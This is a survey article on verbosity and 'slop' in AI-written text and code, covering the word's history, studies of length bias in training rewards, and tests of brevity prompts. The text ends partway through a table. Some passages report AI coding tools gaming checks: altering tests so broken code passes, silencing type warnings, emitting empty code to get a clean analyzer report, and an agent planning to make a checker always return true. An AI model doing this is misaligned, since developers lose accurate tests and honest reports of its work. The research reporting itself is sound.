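# Verbosity and "slop" in AI-written prose and code, and whether asking for conciseness fixes it

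## What "slop" and verbosity mean

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to a written request. Users often find that its first-pass output, meaning what it returns before any revision or feedback, is longer than the task needs. This extra length, in prose or code, is called verbosity. In code it is also called bloat, and includes duplicated lines, functions that are never called, and unnecessary outside packages. Slop is a looser, ruder term for fluent but low-quality AI output that takes more effort to read than it is worth.

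Whether asking a model to be concise improves its output depends on what was wrong with it, since length alone doesn't determine whether an answer is sound or slop.

### Where the word came from

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish of any kind, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Posters on the anonymous forum 4chan applied the word to films and other culture they thought lazy and formulaic. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the earliest such post to February 2010.

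The AI sense of "slop" seems to have arisen in reaction to the image generators of 2022, according to The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times. It began as in-group slang on 4chan, on the programmers' forum Hacker News and in YouTube comments. It spread more widely in May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written answers above its US search results and one of them recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. The developer Simon Willison compared the word with "spam" that month in a blog post, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024). He defined slop as material that someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on a person who did not ask for it, which excludes AI output that its sender has read and stands behind.

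By December 2025 Merriam-Webster had made "slop" its word of the year, defining it as low-quality digital content that people produce with AI, usually in quantity. Like Willison's definition, which is based on review and consent, this one doesn't mention the length of any single piece. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will draw an exact boundary around slop and instead list three typical properties: it is superficially competent, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can mass-produce it. This vagueness makes slop hard to measure. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had to ask 19 experts what they meant by the word before scoring any text for it.

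In September 2025, Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp had coined "workslop" for AI-written memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. The researchers wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. By then, programmers were making much the same complaint about code.

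### What developers complain of

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, examined how programmers use the word "slop". In late September 2025 they searched Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "ai slop" and found 1,154 posts, which they sorted under 15 themes. An AI tool proposed the labels, and one author checked them all and changed 234. Fourteen of the themes fell into three clusters, and the remaining theme, sarcasm, stood alone.

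Their first cluster, review friction, concerns the people who review the code. On most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before it is added to the project. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Reviewers recognized AI code partly by its verbose style and step-by-step comments, and some teams had begun to refuse pull requests over 500 lines.

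Quality degradation, the second cluster, covers damage to software and to the people who write it. Posters described AI tools that deleted a faulty function instead of repairing it, or altered a test so that broken code would pass. In one pull request, the new code exited early and skipped most of the permission checks. Another poster described a designer who built an application with AI and then needed a freelancer to clean it up. The freelancer removed more than 90 of its 100 files.

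In the posts on forces and consequences, developers blamed slop on managers who impose AI tools and on measures that reward quantity, such as contribution counts and bug bounties. These structural causes came up in 256 posts, and the failings of the tools themselves in 227.

Baltes and colleagues see the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource and together they exhaust it. A programmer who submits AI code without reading it saves an afternoon, but takes up reviewers' time, erodes trust between colleagues and degrades documentation that everyone uses. A later survey by the Linux Foundation's research arm is consistent with this view. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) says that respondents estimated AI cuts the time they spend writing code by 52%, while 64% of maintainers of large projects said that reviews now take longer. (Maintainers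 decide what enters an open-source project, one whose code anyone may read and offer to change.) Respondents also put the share of slop among incoming pull requests at about 25%, but that figure is a guess by 111 people rather than a count.

The forum study's sample is biased because a search for "ai slop" finds people who already think in those terms. The posts show the range of complaints but not how common they are. The complaints may also become outdated quickly. Willison later drew attention to a report from Mozilla, whose engineers had used an Anthropic model to find and fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. The engineers wrote that AI bug reports to open-source projects had mostly been unwanted slop a few months earlier, but that the bugs were now "very good".

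Most pull requests that people call slop are fairly small. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, nearly all of them from the ten months before August 2026. Maintainers accepted 11. The median request added 33 lines, although a few enormous ones pulled the mean above 1,400. Maintainers gave the size of the change as a reason in only 37 cases, including some where they thought the change was too small. More often they said that the change made no sense (122) or broke the project's rules on AI (141), and in 439 cases they gave no reason. Shortening these changes would therefore not have addressed most of the stated objections. Two projects supplied about two-fifths of the sample, and the study covers only labeled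 cases, while many maintainers reject slop without labeling it.

### Prompts, agents and the three places for excess

A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, usually from the company that built the product. It can be a single sentence, like the example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* that tells the model it is a coding assistant specializing in Python. Users can add their own standing instructions, which programmers commonly keep in an instruction file, a plain text document stored with the project's code.

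A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads that file when it starts work. The agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, edit code and run commands over many steps, rather than only reply as a chatbot would.

Standing instructions apply to every request, including ones their author didn't foresee. "Be brief" suits a question about a date but may spoil an explanation of a contract. Standing instructions can also accumulate without having much effect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding tests.

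A request for brevity also has to land in the right place, because a model's output can be too long in three.

The answer is the text the user reads. With a coding agent, it is mostly narration, meaning the messages the agent writes between its actions and at the end. Reasoning is the text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers. Users may see little or none of it, but they wait for it and often pay for it. The code is what stays in the project after the conversation ends.

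OpenAI gives developers one setting for "verbosity", which influences how detailed the answer is, and another for "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model reasons first. Turning down verbosity shortens the reply but may not shorten the wait. The verbosity setting also affects code. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, low verbosity gives shorter code with minimal commentary, and higher settings give longer, more structured code with explanations inside it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* treats the length of responses, an agent's narration of its work and the scope of the task it takes on as three behaviors to adjust separately.

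AI-written descriptions of code can be a worse problem than the code itself. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2026), banned AI-written descriptions of code changes from his team in July 2026. They repeated details he could see in the code and left out the general purpose of the change, which he could not. Lamb (2026), who maintains several Apache data projects, makes the same complaint in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* about long descriptions of the code with little about the problem it is meant to solve. Varda's ban affected only the descriptions, which an order to write less code would not have changed.

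### An answer, padded and plain

Suppose someone with a list of customers asks how to remove duplicate rows in Excel. The following answer is invented, but the type is familiar:

> Great question! Duplicate rows are a common problem in spreadsheets, and removing them will keep your data clean. To remove them in Excel, select your table, open the Data tab and click Remove Duplicates. Excel keeps the first copy of each row and deletes the others. You could also use the UNIQUE function, build a pivot table or write a short macro. Excel compares only the columns you tick, so if you tick only the name column, it will delete one of two customers who share a name. In short, select your table, go to the Data tab and click Remove Duplicates, and your duplicate rows will be gone.

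That is 109 words. Here is a version of 23:

> Select your table, open the Data tab and click Remove Duplicates. Excel keeps the first copy of each row and deletes the others.

Four things have gone:

- **Preamble:** the greeting and the remark about clean data. The person already knew that duplicates were a problem.
- **Needless alternatives:** the function, the pivot table and the macro. Each would work for somebody, but this person asked for one way.
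- **Repetition:** the last sentence, which gives the instructions a second time.
- **A caveat the reader needed:** the warning about ticked columns. Without it the person may delete real customers and not notice.

Restoring the warning brings the answer to 49 words, less than half the original. Any instruction to be brief is hard to apply because the warning and the alternatives look alike. Both are extra sentences after the question has been answered, and telling which one matters requires knowing what the reader is about to do.

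### Three possible results

A brevity instruction, meaning words in a prompt that ask for a shorter answer or less code, can have different results. The 49-word answer is an improvement because it is shorter and keeps everything the reader needed. The 23-word answer is a trade-off, since it takes less time to read but loses some safety or accuracy.

Concealment is harder to spot because the output looks cleaner while its defects remain. Baltes and colleagues found a small example in the forum posts they studied. Some programming languages check the kind of each piece of data and warn the programmer when it is wrong. Developers complained that AI tools removed these warnings by declaring the data to be of "any" kind, which turns off the check but leaves the fault in the program.

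To tell these apart, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with and without the instruction, several times over, because its output varies between runs. They then need to measure length, which is easy, as well as visible signs of trouble and actual errors. The visible signs can be measured with readers' ratings or a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it and reports likely faults. Finding actual errors requires a check that does not depend on appearances. For code, this could be hidden tests, which run the code and which the model never sees. For prose, the equivalent is a list of the facts and warnings that a good answer must contain.

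| Result | Length | Visible signs of trouble | Actual errors and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Falls | No misleading drop | No more than before |
| Trade-off | Falls | May go either way | More than before |
| Concealment | Usually falls | Fewer | As many as before, or more |

A shorter answer with the same number of mistakes is still better for someone who only wanted it shorter. But if shortening it removes the signs that would have led the reader to the mistakes, it hides them. An instruction to be concise can also add mistakes and hide them at the same time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a study that reports only how many words or lines the instruction saved.

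## Why trained models write more than is needed

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, and much of the excess length seems to come from this second stage. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several common ways of setting the reward unintentionally favor longer answers.

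### Rewards learned from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. If $R(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$, the usual assumption is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

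$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

The language model then trains to earn a high $R$, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

People often choose the longer answer, sometimes with good reason, because it may contain more. A reward model can therefore predict many of their choices from length alone. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of pairs when humans rated answers to general questions, 60% when upvotes ranked technical answers, and 63% when an AI judged replies in a dialogue. Reward models trained on these preferences magnified these modest imbalances. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

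The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length and less to anything shorter or longer.

| Preference data | Average tokens before training | After normal reward | After length-only reward | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 118 | 58% | 56% |
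| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 252 | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 | 94 | 98 | 63% | 64% |

Each win rate is how often a trained model beat the model it started from, so 50% would mean no gain. Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement.

This result needs caution because AI annotators stood in for people in judging the answers, and they may have favored long ones themselves. Length also can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers drew eight answers to each general question from the original model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so the trained model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

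That work used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which is very small by current standards, but the bias has persisted in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward in reward models that it describes as trained to have no length bias. A correlation doesn't prove a bias, since fuller answers may be better, but training experiments give stronger evidence. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a learned reward doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a correction for length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement evidently didn't depend on the extra thousand tokens.

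Some developers now score answers against a checklist, or rubric, instead of a learned reward. This can also favor length, because an extra paragraph may earn points and rarely loses any. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to items that required something to be present. Longer answers satisfied more of those items, but did no better on items that required something to be absent.

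### Corrections, and what AI judges prefer

The simplest corrections change the reward model's training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines two of them. One balances the sample so that the longer answer isn't preferred too often. The other treats the reward as a quality score plus a fixed amount per token, $r = r_q + \rho \cdot \text{length}$, so that the quality score is less likely to include the effect of length. *CoLD* (2025) describes an alternative that estimates the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracts it.

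These corrections work unevenly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data by length, the resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the normally trained model 57% of the time. On the dialogue data, balancing barely reduced the correlation between length and reward, from 0.67 to 0.62. The longer answer won in most of the examples that the reward model learned most easily, and those examples seem to have dominated its training.

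The Chinese lab MiniMax had a similar experience at larger scale. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that corrections made before reinforcement learning often failed to prevent length bias during it. The lab therefore monitored for the bias throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models overvalue several superficial features at once, so correcting for one can push training toward the others.

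Language models also serve as judges, to compare finished models and to supply training rewards. Recent tests give conflicting results on whether these judges still favor long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of conversations and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in each, about a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023. It used one rubric and one measure of length, and it cautions against generalizing.

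*Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a harder test, using answers padded on purpose. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred the padded version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude leaned toward the unpadded version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. So some judges reward completeness without rewarding filler, and others reward both. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning swayed them more than the order of the answers did.

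The experiments show that a biased reward can lengthen a model's answers. Outsiders seldom see the rewards a developer used, so they can only infer that this explains the padding in any particular commercial chatbot. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) compared 76 assistants and found large differences in verbosity even among highly capable ones, which suggests that a model can be capable without padding its answers.

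### Rewards for checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without using learned preferences. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Length is not part of this reward, but responses still grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

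Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to a division in the training formula. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, to each question $q$. Each answer earns a reward $R_i$, which GRPO converts into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

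$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability of writing token $t$ divided by the old model's. Clipping keeps each update small. The term $S_i$ is the contribution of answer $o_i$, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. The length bias comes from dividing by $L_i$.

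Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Dividing by answer length gives each token a penalty of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer, but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For right answers, the same division favors brevity, because each token of a short answer gets more of the credit.

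The balance between these two effects depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard questions produce more wrong attempts, so training on a hard set makes outputs longer until the model can solve most of it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a simpler training method. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

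Liu and colleagues proposed a small fix called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. In the example above, a wrong answer's advantage becomes −0.5, and with a constant of 1,000 every token's share is −0.0005, however long the answer is.

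Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Under both methods, answers at first grew longer as rewards rose, so some of the extra length may have been useful. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards had leveled off. Dr. GRPO curbed this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems, while reasoning performance held up. They also checked five open-source implementations of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and found that all five divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula doesn't.

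Later authors consider the problem only partly solved. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a similar fix, as partial remedies. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

### From long reasoning to long code

The GRPO experiments measured the total length of the model's output, most of which was reasoning. They don't show whether training that lengthens reasoning also lengthens the final answer or the code.

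There is some evidence that the habit can spread to chat. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding more examples of long reasoning to a chat model's training data improved its scores on science and mathematics, but also led to excessive reflection, self-talk and backtracking in ordinary replies. The model was imitating written examples, so the result doesn't show that the GRPO bias has the same effect.

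Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, along with related work, and found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Kadam considers length-biased reward models and the GRPO bias plausible causes of bloated code, but notes that nobody had studied how either one affects code quality. Longer reasoning might even shorten code by helping the model find a simpler program.

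Some of the excess around code may have a more mundane cause than a general preference for length. In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked ten small models to write single functions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. A correct solution usually ended within the first 100 to 200 tokens, but several models carried on with explanations, tests, alternative versions or nonsense. A general preference for length would not easily explain why CodeLlama-7B often ran close to the limit in Python but not in Java, while Phi4-4B produced excess text in Java but not in Python.

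To cut excess output, Solovyeva and Castor ran the tests while the model was still writing and stopped it as soon as the code passed. This reduced token counts in 35 of 40 model-benchmark combinations without affecting accuracy. The method removes what comes after the solution but doesn't shorten a solution that is itself bloated.

### Padding when the model is unsure

People often ramble when they don't know an answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models for similar behavior, which they called verbosity compensation. They defined it as giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, despite being told to be concise. They chose questions with correct answers of at most three words, asked for a single phrase if possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

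Every model gave verbose responses on all five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B had the lowest reported average rate, at 14%, and Mistral 7B the highest, at 74%. The padding took five forms: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of candidates, needless detail and needless formatting. Asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied that it was very large, when the answer was 3,029. Another, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed pig, donkey and rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes.

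The verbose responses were also less accurate. On questions about research papers, they contained 28 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise responses did, even though the extra words gave them more chances to include it. The researchers also measured higher model uncertainty for verbose responses on all five sets. This is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both the uncertainty and the verbosity. The three-token limit is also so strict that a plain short sentence can count as verbose.

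Newer models still tend to write more when they are wrong, but there are exceptions. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length of wrong reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right reasoning on four benchmarks, although the two ranges overlapped a good deal. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found the same tendency in its ten best models on chemistry problems. On difficult Korean questions, however, *KAIO* (2025) found no detectable difference for most models and the reverse for two. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. For reasoning about code, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that the relationship between wordiness and success varied by model.

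The role of uncertainty is less clear. *The First Token Knows* (2026) found a weak tendency for longer answers to come with lower confidence. On one set of questions, the correlations were between −0.13 and −0.16, and they almost disappeared after controlling for whether the answer was right. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's rate of false statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest, but estimates of its uncertainty had no consistent relationship with length. The evidence that longer answers are more often wrong is stronger than the evidence that uncertainty makes answers longer.

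At least one recent model still lists candidate answers much as the 2024 models did. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gave models ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave "shotgun-style" answers that covered several possible meanings, and wrote far more than other frontier models. The uncertainty here came from the questions, and some users would probably want more than one of the answers.

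### When the reward is only for clean code

Rewards can teach a model to pad, but an experiment with code shows how rewarding brevity instead could also go wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models with a static analyzer. In one version, a program earned 1 if the analyzer reported no faults and 0 otherwise. In early trials, the model learned to submit empty code or only comments, because the analyzer found no faults in them.

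They later compared this reward with one that also counted the share of tests the program passed. The table gives their results on general programming problems for models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Model and reward | Passes all tests | Clean analyzer report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5B, clean report only | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 0.5B, clean report and tests | 31% | 96% | 29% |
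| 7B, before training | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| 7B, clean report only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| 7B, clean report and tests | 67% | 92% | 62% |

The smaller model collapsed almost completely when it was rewarded only for a clean report. The larger one lost just three percentage points on the tests, so this kind of reward can cause collapse but doesn't always. As Kadam points out, the same analyzer supplied the reward and graded the results, which probably inflates the figures for clean reports.

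Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model only for passing tests raised its pass rate on database tasks from 65% to 87%, but the share of its programs with a clean security report fell from 88% to 6%.

None of these rewards included length, so applying the lesson to brevity is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since an empty file is also the shortest possible program. Singhal and colleagues found some direct evidence in prose. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training did not improve the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained model's answers.

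If the reward includes tests, an empty file no longer passes, but a model can still cheat. Kadam notes that a program written to handle only the test cases counts as correct, and cites a training run in which an agent planned to make the checking function always return "true".

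## Padding and slop in prose, and how far prompts remove them

Length is only a small part of what people mean when they call a text slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues consulted 19 experts from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition, while only five mentioned verbosity. An instruction to be brief may also remove some of the other faults, if the words cut are irrelevant or repeated.

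### What makes a text slop

Shaib and colleagues sorted the replies into three themes and seven codes, or kinds of fault.

| Theme | Code | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Little substance for the length |
| | Relevance | Material that doesn't bear on the task |
| Information quality | Factuality | Errors or invented claims |
| | Bias | A slant, or no point of view where the text needs one |
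| Style quality | Structure | Repetition, or sentences built on a template |
| | Coherence | Poor organization |
| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or unsuitable language |

Five professional copy-editors then applied the codes to real texts in a trial round, and three of them went on to mark 71 news articles and 41 short answers each. The articles were a mix of human and AI writing, and the answers were models' replies to questions people had typed into a search engine. Each editor read the whole text, decided whether it was slop, then highlighted each faulty passage and gave it one or more codes.

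The editors mostly agreed on which passages were bad. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. A measure less affected by uneven labels gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low. One reader's opinion that a prompt has removed the slop is therefore weak evidence.

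Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.63. All seven codes predicted this judgment, with irrelevance the strongest predictor, followed by low density and poor tone. Among the search answers alone, the best predictors were factual errors and poor structure. The editors called some of these slop even though the answers averaged 55 words and had little room for padding.

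Automatic detection worked badly. A statistical model using only sentence structure did best, scoring 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, given the same guide as the editors, labeled 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors. They caught at most 12% of the texts the editors had marked as slop. Newer models may do better, but no detector could match editors who disagree this much. GPT-5 also did poorly at finding the faulty passages, even though the editors agreed on those.

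### What fills a long answer

Length is much easier to measure. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,024 questions from each of five datasets: general instructions, Google searches, Bing searches, and questions about stories and about tweets. Each question had a reference answer, usually written by a person. These averaged between 4 and 68 tokens, depending on the dataset, and nearly all the models wrote more. On the Google questions, where the reference answers averaged 27 tokens, GPT-4o-mini averaged 142. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged more than 1,200 on every dataset.

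Two of the researchers then went through 500 answers by hand and sorted the text into six categories.

| Category | Example or description | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when the question is the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional information | Paris is a center of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | Unrelated remarks and runaway repetition | 18% |
| Explanation | The steps that lead to the answer | 12% |
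| Conversation | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant text | A summary of what the answer has already covered | about 2% |

Much of the irrelevant text came from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 families, which are small and now old, so the share of irrelevant text is probably lower in current chatbots. Additional information and explanation may be more lasting problems, since the newer models in the sample produced more of both than the older ones.

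*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* tests more recent models, up to the end of 2025. Its 304 prompts all have a short sufficient answer. They are vague messages such as "help", simple factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. If the shortest sufficient answer has $B$ characters and the model's answer has $L$, the excess is $\max(0, L-B)$. The benchmark takes the median excess in each of the three groups and averages the medians.

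The most concise of the 76 models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with an average excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and other facts. Models also differed in which kinds of answer they padded. GLM-4.7 typically added 2 characters to a line of code and 139 to its reply to a vague message. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance.

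### What a request for brevity removes

Poddar and colleagues tried several instructions on the same questions. They checked the results with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. If that sequence has $m$ words, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

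The precision and recall figures below are averages over the ten open models in the study, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Cut in length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 | 52 |
| Answer briefly | 38% | 20 | 49 |
| Stay within the typical length for similar questions | 38% | 17 | 48 |
| Stay within a length that a trained model predicts | 53% | 21 | 44 |
| Give only the minimal answer | 60% | 30 | 43 |
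| Give the minimal answer and useful extras, but no repetition or politeness | Smaller | 19 | 49 |
| Follow ten example answers | Minimal | 14 | 29 |

In tests by Poddar and colleagues, shorter answers had lower recall, and for some models the drop was large. When Gemma-2-9B gave only minimal answers, its recall fell from 57 to 37. Poddar and colleagues still conclude that shorter answers kept their quality or improved, because a combined score for precision and recall generally went up. That conclusion is too generous, since removing surplus words raises precision even if the answer gets no better in any other way.

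Some of that loss is surely harmless. When asked how many meters are in 29 centimeters, Gemma gave "0.29", which is a good answer but would share few words with a full sentence. ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish this from the loss of something the reader needed, so measuring how brevity affects accuracy requires a different kind of test.

When asked to drop the conversational parts, Gemma sometimes dropped explanations and additional information too. Phi-3-small and Llama 3.1 8B often failed to shorten their answers properly.

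Two alternatives to prompting did no better. Cutting an answer off early is risky because about 19% of responses didn't start with the minimal answer, usually because the model opened with pleasantries. When Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini (trained it further) on human-written answers, its answers were about 25% longer relative to the references.

### Length settings

OpenAI's help page on response length lists low, medium (the default) and high as the verbosity levels for its GPT-5 models. None imposes a limit, but developers can cap the number of tokens. No setting enforces a minimum length, so the page recommends asking for one in the prompt. A tight cap may cut a response off after the pleasantries but before the answer.

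OpenRouter's *Verbosity*, a page from a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists five levels, from "low" to "max".

These settings may not always work as described. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that low verbosity had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The thread also shows what appears to be a hidden instruction that gives the model a desired verbosity from 1 to 10. If it is genuine, the low setting is itself an instruction to be brief, added by OpenAI. This evidence is thin, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1.

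### Redundant, but easier to read

Readers can object to an answer's padding and still like how it reads. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, took 363 questions from the forum Stack Overflow about hardware description languages, the code engineers use to design chips. For these questions, 19 engineers compared the answer the asker had accepted with one from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4.

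| Engineers' judgment | Accepted human answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| More readable of the two | 35.1% | 58.3% |

"Redundant" here means that the central part of the answer included repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions, and "verbose" means that the answer had unnecessary background or summaries. Despite the extra material, the model's answer missed some or all of the human's accepted solution in 49% of cases, although it may have offered a different one that also worked.

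The gap in redundancy is probably somewhat inflated. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced them. On Stack Overflow, different people also post alternative solutions as separate answers, so any single human answer tends to look focused. Still, these biases are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 66%.

Hu and colleagues built a system to prune the answers. A model first identifies the kind of question and drafts an answer, which the system splits into solutions and surrounding text. Three copies of the model, acting as proposer, challenger and reflector, debate which solutions to keep. The system then keeps, compresses or deletes each piece of surrounding text, depending on the kind of question. In one example, the draft had two fixes for a faulty program, followed by a block of code that combined them. After the debate, the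 system removed the combined block because it added nothing new.

The average number of solutions fell by 37%, from 4.0 to 2.5, and the surrounding text shrank by 31%. An AI judge's scores rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5 for the solutions and from 3.72 to 4.23 for the surrounding text. About 98% of the deleted passages had no counterpart in the accepted human answer, but this is weak evidence that the deletions were safe. A short human answer leaves out nearly everything, so deleting a useful warning would also count as safe if the human hadn't thought of it. The results also don't show whether engineers would still find the pruned answers more readable than human ones.

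They also tried one prompt that told the model to remove redundancy but keep different solutions. The table shows how much of the accepted solution appeared in each version.

| Model | Before pruning | Single prompt | Multi-step system |
|---|---|---|---|
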